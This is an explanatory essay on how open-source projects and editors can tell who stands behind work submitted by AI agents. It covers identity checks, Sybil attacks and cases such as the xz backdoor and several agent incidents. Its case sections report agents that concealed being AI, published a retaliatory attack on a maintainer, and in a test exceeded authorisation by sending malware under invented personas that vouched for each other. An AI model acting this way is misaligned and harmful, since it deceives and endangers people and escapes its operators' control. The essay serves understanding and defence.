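# Verifying who stands behind work submitted by AI agents acting under human identities

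## What does it mean for a person to stand behind submitted work?

Open-source software projects, magazines, freelance platforms, academic journals and conferences all take in work from people they never meet. Intake, the process of receiving, screening and accepting that work, developed on the assumption that a human was submitting it. AI agents have weakened that assumption. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent: a large language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has access to tools. Software queries the model, carries out the tool actions in its reply, feeds the results back and repeats until the task is done. With suitable tools, an agent can open an account, write something, submit it and answer the replies. An agent's operator is the person or organisation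 that starts it and can stop it.

Suppose volunteers maintain a free charting library on the code-hosting site GitHub, and they receive a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) from an account with the name Paula Brandt, a photograph and a short biography. The change fixes a real bug in twelve lines, and the covering note is polite. The maintainer who can accept the change is able to read the code and run the tests, but she does not know whether Paula Brandt is a real person, whether the person behind the account also owns the two other new accounts that sent fixes that week, or whether anybody read the twelve lines before they were submitted. She also does not know whom to ask if the code turns out in six months to contain a security hole, or whether asking would have any effect.

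GitHub's rules do little to settle this question. Its terms of service that took effect in April 2026 require a valid email address to open a free personal account, but make a real name optional. They also require that a human create the account, limit each person to one free personal account, and make the holder responsible for everything that happens under it. Users agree to these terms when they sign up, but an email address does not verify that they keep these promises. The author's name on a code change is even weaker evidence, because Git, the program that records the changes, takes the name and email from settings on the author's own computer. freeCodeCamp's *Git has a feature to "sign" commits* describes a change that appeared on GitHub under the name of someone who had not made it.

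### Five claims that people run together

"There is a real person behind this" can mean at least five things. The table gives each meaning a short name and a case where it is true but the others are false, except any that it logically implies.

| Short name | The claim | A case where it holds and the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A person exists behind the submission. | Somebody started the agent, but under a made-up name and with forty other accounts. He has not read its output and has left no trail. |
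| Identity | This is a particular legal person. | A man opened several accounts with his own passport and lets strangers work through them. He has never seen the work and lives beyond the institution's reach. |
| Uniqueness | This person is not also behind other accounts. | An operator keeps to a single account under a made-up name, lets the agent submit unread work, and will vanish if trouble comes. |
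| Involvement | This person did the work, or read it. | A programmer writes every line herself, under one of her three pseudonyms, and can drop any of them at will. |
| Answerability | Someone can make this person answer for the work. | An anonymous seller with several accounts leaves a deposit that the platform may keep if the work is bad. He has not read what his agent delivers. |

Existence differs from the other four claims because they all presuppose it. Apart from that, evidence for one claim is poor evidence for another, and much of the confusion about "verified" contributors comes from treating a check on one claim as a check on all five.

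The seller with the deposit is accountable only in a limited sense, because the platform can take his money but could not find him if the damage were larger. A fully accountable person is a real person whom the institution can find, who accepted responsibility for the submission, and who can bear consequences for it. This does not strictly require uniqueness or involvement. The head of a company, for example, can answer for a report she never opened. A maintainer may still care most about involvement, because someone who has read the code can explain it, and she may not mind never learning that person's legal name. A journal that wants three independent referees needs uniqueness most.

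Renée DiResta, who researches online manipulation at Georgetown University, makes similar distinctions in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. She separates uniqueness, identity, personal attributes and delegated authority, and argues that people should be able to prove the narrowest claim a situation requires. Her example is an activist under an authoritarian government who may need to prove that she is human but would be in danger if she had to reveal who she is. An institution that demands identity when it only needs uniqueness excludes such people and may gain nothing by doing so.

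### Four ways for an agent to submit work

An agent can submit work openly as an agent. GitHub permits "machine accounts", which an individual human sets up and is responsible for, and some commercial coding agents have their own labelled bot accounts. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) collected pull requests from five coding agents and identified Devin's by searching for its bot account. The recipient can tell from such a label that software did the work, but may not be able to tell who ordered it.

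Work is far more ambiguous when an agent submits it through its operator's real account. The same study had to search for such work using indirect signs, such as a standard prefix in the name of the branch (the working copy that holds the change) or a line crediting the agent as co-author. These signs are optional. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), some agents never add a co-author line, users of others can switch it off, and some developers go to considerable lengths to remove the traces. But an agent's work often looks like its operator's without any wish to deceive, simply because nobody has arranged for it to be distinguishable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI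 Identity*, report that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while the rest run them on shared access keys or on credentials that belong to human staff.

An agent can also submit work under an invented person's name, picture and history. Existence still holds, since some operator started the agent, but nothing in the account leads to that operator.

The identity may also be real but belong to someone else. In account rental, a verified person lets another party, or an agent, work through the account. DiResta expects such "mule" accounts to appear around any system that issues proof of personhood, as they have in banking and telecoms. In theft, the person named on the account knows nothing about it. The two cases may look identical to the institution until it tries to hold someone responsible. Someone who rented out an account broke a promise and can lose the account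 for it, but banning a theft victim punishes a person who did nothing wrong and doesn't affect the operator.

These four routes describe whose name is on the work. DiResta instead distinguishes how the agent relates to the person. An agent may act *as* a person, which is impersonation; *on behalf of* a person, as a tool with delegated authority; or *instead of* a person, substituting its own judgment for theirs, often without anyone outside being able to tell. Suppose Paula Brandt is real. If she asked her agent to fix that particular bug, read the result and sent it, the agent acted on her behalf. If she told it to contribute to open-source projects and left it unsupervised, it chose the library, the bug and the wording of the note, and it acted in her place. The recipient gets the same pull request from the same account either way. Robbes and colleagues describe how developers set permissions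 for each tool, so that an agent may always use it, must ask each time, or may never use it. Much of the boundary between "on behalf of" and "instead of" therefore depends on settings on the operator's machine, which the recipient ordinarily never sees.

When nobody can tell which of the three relations holds, responsibility becomes unclear, which DiResta calls attribution collapse. Her example is MJ Rathbun, an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code, while its operator stayed hidden. She distinguishes this from Sybil collapse, in which one human runs a thousand convincing agents and any system that counts participants, such as a petition, a rating or a vote, stops working. The two problems need different remedies. A perfect guarantee of one account per person would protect a petition, but the maintainer still could not tell who decided to send the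 patch.

### Why an email address used to be enough

A working email address establishes none of the five claims, but institutions managed with one anyway, most likely because the work itself required so much effort. A plausible patch, article or referee's report took a person hours or weeks, and a sender who had not done the work was likely to fail at the first follow-up question. Anyone who could answer had probably put in the effort, and few people had the stamina to do so under ten names. The epigraph of Douceur's 2002 computer science paper, *The Sybil Attack*, is a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that some believe one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". For most purposes, limited time and energy kept the number of personas low enough.

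DiResta lists the simple hurdles that websites added, starting with the distorted-text puzzles known as CAPTCHAs, then checkboxes that quietly scored mouse movements, then phone numbers, which were harder to get than email addresses until virtual numbers arrived. Outside high-stakes fields such as banking, these hurdles were usually meant to keep the number of accounts roughly in line with the number of people, and hardly ever to identify those people. Attribution was loose long before AI agents. Bitergia, which sells tools for tracking contributors, reports in *The Road Ahead for Identity Management in Open Source* that shared corporate accounts and inconsistent aliases made it hard to establish who had written parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

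AI then came to resemble people more closely online while becoming cheaper to use at scale, according to *Personhood credentials* (2024), which proposed a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The resemblance undermines follow-up questions as a test, because an agent that can write a passable patch can usually discuss it passably too. The low cost removes the limit that time and energy placed on how much one person could submit.

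In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million requests, roughly six times the March number. GitHub's figures also put total pushes (uploads of code) for the year at 17.9 billion, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026). These figures do not measure how much work arrives with nobody behind it, since a person may have carefully edited an agent's draft. But agent involvement is now so common that it no longer helps a maintainer pick out suspicious cases.

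### Identity proofing

The most direct way to replace the old presumption is to ask for papers. Identity proofing means checking, usually with documents and a live image, which legal person is opening an account. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of the US standards institute's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), divides the procedure into three steps:

1. Resolution: the service collects documents and details, enough to single out one person among those it serves.
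2. Validation: it confirms that the documents are genuine and checks the details against a reliable source, such as the records of the office that issued a driving licence.
3. Verification: it confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the documents belong, often by comparing the photograph on the licence with a fresh image of the applicant's face.

NIST allows other methods for the last step, such as a code that the applicant receives and sends back, but rules out quiz questions about personal history. In the fully automated remote version, no staff take part and the applicant uses a device that the service does not control. This version best suits a platform with millions of users, but it is also the most exposed to the photorealistic generated images of identity documents and the live video face-changing filters that DiResta describes.

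Even flawless identity proofing establishes who someone is only when the account opens. The service then links a password, key or similar credential to the account, and each later login shows only that somebody has that credential. Proofing therefore gives no protection against people who willingly rent out their accounts, since they are the people their documents show. It also doesn't show whether the account holder was involved in the work, and it can establish that a person has only one account only within a single service's records.

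### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to sign the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the file has not changed since. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible in practice.

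The check establishes control of a key. On GitHub, a commit (a recorded change to the code) gets a "Verified" mark if its signature matches a key that the platform recognises. Bots can sign commits and get the same mark, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. If one person writes a change and another commits it, the signature may not guarantee that the author consented, and GitHub marks the commit only "Partially verified" if the author has switched on a stricter setting. Commits that GitHub has verified stay verified even if the owner later revokes the key. This keeps the project's history stable, but a change signed with a stolen key before anyone noticed the theft also keeps its mark.

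If other evidence already connects a signing key to a person, a signature made with that key is strong evidence that the person, or software with access to the key, released this exact file. It does not show whether the person read the file first.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate participants. Douceur named the attack and showed why it is hard to prevent. He considered a network of computers whose only information about each other comes from messages. He argued that without a trusted central authority, two parties can directly convince a third that they are distinct only by performing a task that one party could not.

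Such tests require resources, and an attacker may have enough to pass several times. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit, they can present at least ρ identities (rounded down to a whole number). For example, if a hobbyist with an old laptop can pass the test, someone with fifty times the resources can pass it fifty times. The system must also test everyone at once. If it tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can pass, free the same resources and pass again under another name, without limit.

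Douceur was writing about computing power, storage and bandwidth, so applying his argument to human institutions is an analogy, but an uncomfortably close one. A project that asks newcomers for a small, competent first contribution is setting a resource test, and it tests them one at a time. When the scarce resource was a person's working hours, ρ was close to one for almost everybody. It is far larger for an operator with a fleet of agents, and the project can't make the test much harder without losing hobbyists it wants to keep.

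Douceur also considered vouching, in which established members state that a newcomer can be trusted. If a system admits anyone for whom *q* accepted members vouch, an attacker who gets *q* false members in, by whatever means, can have them vouch for any number of others. Raising *q* makes it harder to get the first false members in but doesn't limit how many can follow. Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority that certifies identities, openly or implicitly, and warned that many already rely on one without noticing, such as the bodies that hand out internet addresses. His model leaves out physical contact, which people can have but his computers could not. Members of a project sometimes meet in person, and Douceur observed that existing schemes for establishing human identities online generally depended on some such contact.

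## How have unidentified agents got into open-source projects?

An open-source project has to judge most newcomers by their accounts and their code. A contributor copies the project's code to their own account, changes the copy and opens a pull request, which shows the maintainers every line added or removed, along with a written explanation. The project's automated tests usually run on the change. A maintainer then reads it, may ask for corrections, and merges or closes the pull request. On a public project, strangers can read the exchange and join in.

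The maintainer can look up the sender's profile, the age of the account and its public record of earlier work. Some people in the technology industry treat a programmer's GitHub activity as a rough measure of how productive a recruit would be, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). People with no particular interest in a project therefore still have a reason to send it code. A contributor whose changes keep proving sound may eventually get the right to merge other people's changes and publish releases. Most projects base that promotion on the contributor's record and don't ask for identity documents at that point either.

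### The xz backdoor

The best-known abuse of this system predates capable agents. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021 it had one active maintainer, Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. Late that year an account named Jia Tan began to send small, competent patches, which Collin accepted. During 2022 several other accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had limited capacity and that the project was a hobby. Jia Tan was the obvious person to help, and by 2023 that account could merge changes and publish releases.

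In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands through the service that handles remote logins. The project had checked Jia Tan's work for more than two years, and the work had been good. By the time the malicious work arrived, Jia Tan was also reviewing changes to the project. Outsiders would have struggled to find the backdoor too, because part of it was in the packaged release but not in the public code.

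Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the database PostgreSQL, found the xz backdoor by accident. He noticed that logins on a machine he was testing took about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the bad versions had reached mostly test editions of the large Linux distributions.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name covered one person or a team. Many people who have studied the mailing list suspect that the same party ran the supporting accounts, but that remains an inference. Of the five claims, the project had good evidence for existence and involvement. Jia Tan understood the code and could answer any question about it. Maintainers tend to value that kind of evidence most, and here it helped the attacker. The attacker still had to put in more than two years of skilled work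 to take over a single project.

### Kai Gritun

An account named Kai Gritun earned less trust, but much faster. The security company Socket, which reported the case in February 2026, counted 103 pull requests from the account in 95 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) within two weeks. An AI agent was running the account, which did not disclose this. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* lists Nx, a tool for building software, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of rules for checking code, among the projects that merged the account's changes.

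Kai Gritun averaged about seven pull requests a day, but barely more than one per repository. To the maintainers of any one project, the account would have looked like an ordinary newcomer making an ordinary first contribution. Douceur described a similar weakness in systems that test newcomers one at a time, but here the tests were spread over dozens of projects whose maintainers had no reason to share information. The pattern was visible on the account's public profile, but a maintainer reviewing a small, working change has little reason to look there, and seven pull requests in a day isn't proof of anything by itself.

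The maintainers checked the code, which was apparently good enough. They didn't notice that the sender was an AI agent because no step in the process required them to check. The agent's own emails revealed what it was. It wrote to maintainers looking for paid work and cited its merged pull requests as proof of competence. In a message to Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who works at Socket, it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent.

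Apostol calls the activity reputation farming. The term fits the effect, since the account's record grew very quickly, but it also suggests a plan, and there is little evidence of one. An operator who wanted a trusted account for a later attack would probably not have had it announce itself to an employee of a security company. The search for paid work suggests a simpler motive, which is money. Getting a patch or two merged also doesn't give a contributor the powers that Jia Tan had. The case shows that an agent can get through the first stage of earning trust in many projects at once, but not whether it could get through the later stages, where a maintainer decides to share control.

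### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026 its volunteer maintainers were dealing with a surge of poor contributions made with coding agents, and they had adopted a rule that new code needs a human in the loop who can demonstrate an understanding of the change. That is a test of involvement. A contributor could pass it under any name.

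In February an account named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request offering matplotlib a small speed improvement. It addressed an issue (a public note about a bug or a wanted change) that the maintainers had labelled as suitable for beginners. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, considered the submission clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crustacean emoji, a common badge among users of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The maintainers recognised the agent quickly, largely because nobody had made much effort to hide it.

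The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. The post named him, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and mixed invented details with real ones. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) called it an attempt to bully code into widely used software by attacking the reputation of its gatekeeper. He assumed that whoever had deployed the agent was in theory responsible, but he had no idea who that was. No company could switch the agent off, because OpenClaw runs on private machines.

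In a second post, Shambaugh answered readers who asked why he hadn't merged the code if it was good. Writing up the issue, including the solution and the measurements, had taken him longer than making the change would have. He did it so that a beginner could learn on a real but low-stakes task, and that effort is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so an ordinary review would also have rejected the change. Shambaugh also estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

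Many readers suspected that a person had written the attack. For his third post, Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours without a break. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. No single person works like that, so the record is good evidence that software was running the account, but it can't rule out that somebody told the software at the start to retaliate against anyone who obstructed it.

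He also invited the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. Like a digital signature, the key would show that whoever posted it controlled the account, but not who they were.

The operator came forward anonymously. By their own account, which Shambaugh published in his fourth post, they had set up the agent as a kind of social experiment, to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had not ordered the attack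 or read it before it appeared. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The operator could post to the agent's blog, which is decent evidence that they controlled it. They also supplied the file that set the agent's personality, which included lines calling it a "scientific programming God" and telling it not to back down. Apart from some missing lines at the end, the text matched a version the agent had posted. But both copies came from accounts the operator controlled, and Shambaugh had no logs of what happened on the operator's machine. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator could not say when some of the most combative lines were added.

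Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an agent. He was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation in some detail. The question remained unsettled after the operator came forward. Even with a confession, a configuration file and a public record of the account's activity, the person best placed to judge still saw a 25% chance that a human had been behind the attack.

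The operator's name never became public. Shambaugh had found clues to their location and demographic, but didn't share them for fear of starting a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. This gave him a little accountability, but only because the operator cooperated voluntarily.

The same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's story and printed quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and issued a statement, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh argued that this is how a working system of reputation corrects itself, but that it does not work on an agent that nobody can trace to an operator. He called for rules that would make operators traceable and liable.

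### The AI Security Institute's test agents

The last case began at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it was running agents on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

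That agent sent a pull request containing hidden malware to myNetwork, a real network-scanning program. The project's maintainers had no connection to the test, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The agent had picked them by mistake. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the developer's email address used a domain name that also appeared in the test environment, and the agent took the project for a way into its target.

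Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was the first to object. After more than 20 failed internship applications that summer, he was looking for projects to help with to build up his GitHub record. He warned on the project's page that the change hid malware. The agent responded through two accounts it had created. The first, which had sent the change, denied that it hid malware. The second, presented as an engineer in Germany, then said the update was clean and pressed for its acceptance. According to the diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

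Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, and stuck to his warning. The developer of myNetwork agreed and rejected the update for security reasons. In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code and mentions the suspicious member of the public separately. The Reuters account, based on archived messages and emails from the time, shows that Demir, a bystander, raised the alarm before the maintainer rejected the code.

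While Demir was testing malicious code from the agent, it briefly had access to his isolated environment, according to the same diagram. Access to his ordinary computer could have been much worse.

Demir believed he was arguing with a human hacker, partly because the other party was lying, and learned the truth only when AISI contacted him. AISI had found out on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff contained the incident within about an hour and later reviewed every run, more than 212,000 messages in total, as The Record reports. Only AISI, the operator, linked the invented accounts to a responsible organisation. If the operator had been a private individual with no monitoring and no wish to own up, Demir and the developer would probably still think they had caught a person.

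GitHub had not established the link either. It had already suspended one account for hosting malicious material, and the agent appealed, according to SC Media. Agents running in separate tests also passed accounts between them, so that several agents used the same one, whereas the usual worry about uniqueness is that one person stands behind many accounts. After the incident came to light, GitHub suspended the invented personas' accounts.

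The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude about agents in general. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination ordinary customers don't get. In some runs it also gave them the wrong prompt, which made the task look impossible to solve within its intended limits. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, can't say how likely they are elsewhere, and doesn't know how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. However, some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

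Experts disagree about how surprising this is. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She argued that talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Willison also found it unsurprising, given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, but its October follow-up (2026) also treats alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as its developers and users intend, as a contributing cause. By then AISI had tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

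Much of this argument is irrelevant to a maintainer. The test conditions affect how often an agent will try something like this, but not how well a project copes when one does. The incident was a realistic trial of the project's response, because the project was real and neither Demir nor the developer knew that a test was going on.

### Would knowing the sender have helped?

None of the projects found out for itself who had sent the code. Whoever used the name Jia Tan is still unidentified. Kai Gritun disclosed that it was an agent but not who operated it. MJ Rathbun's operator confessed anonymously. AISI is the only operator whose identity is public, because it published a report.

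If GitHub had required identity documents from every account holder, an agent that opened its own accounts, as the one in AISI's test did, would have needed forged papers or a willing human, and either would have slowed it down. The operators of Kai Gritun and MJ Rathbun could have shown their own passports and then left their agents to work. Shambaugh would have benefited greatly, because GitHub would have known whom to contact on the first day. The maintainers who merged Kai Gritun's patches would have benefited much less, because they still wouldn't have known whether the verified person had read the code. Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, and anyone prepared to do that could probably have produced convincing papers.

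Reading the code has had mixed results in these cases too. It stopped the malware in myNetwork, although Demir and the developer were wrong about what kind of sender they faced. It would have kept MJ Rathbun's patch out of matplotlib on technical grounds. It let Kai Gritun's changes through, which may have been right if a project wants only working code. It failed in xz, where the attacker had become a trusted reviewer and kept part of the backdoor out of the public code.

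Reading also works only if somebody does it and holds out under pressure. Supporting accounts wore down Collin over months, MJ Rathbun's blog post attacked Shambaugh's reputation, and the second account on myNetwork tried to make Demir doubt what he had seen. In two of these cases, knowing whether the voices in the discussion belonged to separate people would have helped the maintainer, even without any names. A single invented colleague nearly made Demir back down. AISI concluded that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it. On myNetwork, that vigilance came from a student who happened to be looking for something to put on his résumé.

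## How do false identities get past editors and freelance platforms?

Editors who commission freelance journalists usually have less to test than software maintainers, who can run the finished code. A pitch, the short proposal for an article, describes reporting that has mostly not happened yet, among people the editor has never met. The editor judges it by how it reads, by an exchange of emails and by the writer's earlier articles. A language model can write the pitch and the emails, and the writer needs only one careless editor to get a first article published.

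### Margaux Blanchard

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelance who called herself Margaux Blanchard. Wired published a feature about couples who married inside online games such as Minecraft. Business Insider ran two personal essays, one about having a first child at 45, and Index on Censorship, a magazine about free expression, printed a piece on the difficulties journalists face in Guatemala. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, written for the trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt (2025) looked for the articles' sources and found no trace of many of them. The Wired feature quoted a Chicago wedding officiant who supposedly specialised in virtual ceremonies, but no such officiant appears to exist. All six publications eventually took the articles down.

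Until then, the articles served as credentials for the next pitch. An editor named Mike, who may have heard from Blanchard before she had any published articles, asked for samples and received two academic papers. She had pasted her name over the authors' names on the first pages but missed a surname at the top of the later pages. He admitted that he might have believed her if she had already had bylines in well-known titles. An editor who accepts a byline as evidence relies on a check that an earlier editor may never have made. Kai Gritun's merged pull requests served as credentials in much the same way.

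Blanchard raised no alarm during editing at Wired, because she answered every note promptly and politely. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the trouble began at payment, when she could not supply enough information for the payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably human-written. Wired concluded that it was an AI fabrication only after examining the details more closely and exchanging more emails with the writer. The magazine conceded that the piece had not received the fact-check and senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

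The payments system, which exists for bookkeeping, came closer to identity proofing than anything the editors did. But it is a poor safeguard, because it caught Blanchard only after publication, and both Index on Censorship and the youth politics site Naked Politics had paid for their articles.

Jacob Furedi, who edits Dispatch, a small publication for long reportage, stopped Blanchard before commissioning anything. In August 2025 she offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained on human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for Dispatch. He could find nothing about Gravemont online and asked how she had heard of it. She answered fluently that the place didn't advertise itself and that she had pieced the story together from interviews and public records requests. When he asked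 to see the requests, she told him her fee and how many days she wanted to spend there but ignored the question. Gravemont does not exist, and Furedi's tip led to Press Gazette's investigation.

His first question asked for an explanation, which a language model can produce as easily as it produced the pitch, but his second asked for documents that a public office would have a record of. An editor at another magazine, who asked Tobitt not to name them, set a similar test by accident. When turning down a vague pitch, the editor made up an example of the kind of source the story would need. Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with the made-up source.

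Nobody has established who Blanchard was. Days after the first report, an account in her name appeared on X, and its owner claimed to be "Andrew Frelon", the pseudonym of a web safety specialist in Quebec. Frelon wrote on his blog that he had built an agentic system that found or invented trends, then wrote and sent pitches "mostly without intervention". If that were true, Blanchard would have been an agent, not a person using a chatbot. But Tobitt (2025), in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*, gives good reasons for doubt. Frelon had tagged the post "satire" and "fiction", and he had earlier posed as the spokesman of an AI-generated band without its creators' knowledge. The X account also showed a different woman from the one on Blanchard's email account. MJ Rathbun's operator could at least post to the agent's own blog, but Frelon showed control only of an account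 that appeared after the exposure, which is no evidence of who sent the pitches.

### People behind borrowed names

Steve Dinneen, who edits City AM Magazine in London, traced one pitch to a man using AI under a false name. Dinneen had asked on social media for odd feature ideas and received about 300 replies. One, about the city's fried chicken shops, came from "Joseph Wales", supposedly a US-based writer. Dinneen was tired by the time he read it and became suspicious only after about three emails. The sender was Wilson Kaharua, who lived in Nairobi and had written for copywriting agencies before chatbots changed that trade. In a video interview that Tobitt recounts, Kaharua told Dinneen that he was not a scammer. He said he generated pitches with the Chinese model DeepSeek and would have researched the article online, with help from relatives in London.

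In 2026, editors at Undark, an American science magazine, received an elaborate, obviously AI-written pitch about a Vietnam War scheme that drafted men with low IQ scores. They pressed for a video meeting and finally got a voice call. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, by Undark's editor Tom Zeller Jr., describes the caller as a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan and did not know the material in her own pitch. Follow-up questions still worked by telephone because she had to answer them herself.

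The impersonation of Caroline Williams, an established science journalist in the UK, was harder to catch. In June 2026 the news section of *Science* published an article under her name about how the heartbeat affects the brain. She had not written it, and *Science* paid for it. The impostor used her name and past work, and dealt with editors and scientists only by email. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reports that the impostor even asked for quotes from scientists Williams had known for years. One of them found the tone odd.

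In August the impostor pitched Nature. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, exchanged several rounds of emails with the sender before they realised something was wrong. Nature's features editor alerted Williams, who posted warnings on LinkedIn. An editor at Science saw them in mid-September, and Science then replaced the article with a statement. Williams said she reported the identity theft to the UK police, who opened and closed the case very quickly.

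An editor who searched for Blanchard's sources would have exposed her, but a search for Caroline Williams would have confirmed a real journalist with the right expertise and a long record, which is why her name was worth taking. Checking the facts might not have helped either. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the published story was accurate, although Cutts notes that two of its quotations came from other writers' articles.

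*Science*'s analysis after publication, using the detector Pangram, indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI. Cutts got a result of 100% AI-generated for the pitch to *Nature*, though she does not regard this as conclusive. Even a perfect detector would show only how the words were produced, not whether a person or an agent was sending them. *The age of impersonators and AI* (Looi, 2026) reports that Linda Geddes of *The Guardian*, who was also impersonated, looked for her own impostor, and that her findings suggest a handful of people or even just one.

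Invented bylines also serve people who want publicity more than fees. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) examines four prolific writers on cryptocurrency whose work had appeared in outlets including Forbes and Entrepreneur. None of the publications Waugh asked could verify the writers' credentials, and two removed articles. Several of the writers had promoted coins linked to one public relations agency, among them Gladius, which later collapsed. Gladius dates from 2017, so some of this promotion probably predates chatbots capable of writing the articles.

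### What editors check now

In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication could not reliably check for unauthorised use of AI (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). Press Gazette reported the figure while launching a product to fill that gap. The tool combines several AI detectors in one dashboard and can warn an editor inside the publishing system. It may save editors from some embarrassing mistakes, but it could miss an impostor who writes well, and it could flag an honest journalist who used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph.

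Other editors have started contacting writers outside email. Looi, who commissions health and science journalists, planned with his colleagues to confirm each writer through a second channel, such as LinkedIn or WhatsApp. He had also heard at a conference that Science now insists on a video call with every journalist. A message to an account that the real Caroline Williams had used for years would have quickly exposed the person impersonating her. A message to Blanchard's account would have reached whoever was using that name, and the editor would have had only the account's short history to raise suspicion.

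A video call helps catch someone who is hiding their face or does not know their own story. But Kaharua was willing to appear on video once Dinneen had found him, and face filters make video less reliable. Some editors ask callers to touch their faces, which is supposed to disrupt a filter, but several people told Looi that the latest filters had already made that test obsolete.

Checking the reporting takes more work but is probably more informative. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor, began asking writers for identification from the people they had interviewed. This makes it much harder to pass off an invented source, but it also means asking interviewees to hand over documents for a magazine article, and some have good reasons to refuse.

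An editor's simplest defence is to commission writers they already know. Dinneen said that the flood of bad pitches pushes him back towards writers he trusts, which leaves him without new voices. Nature's Brendan Maher told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. This harms honest beginners, and editors can hardly see the harm because nobody learns which good articles those beginners would have written.

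### Account rental

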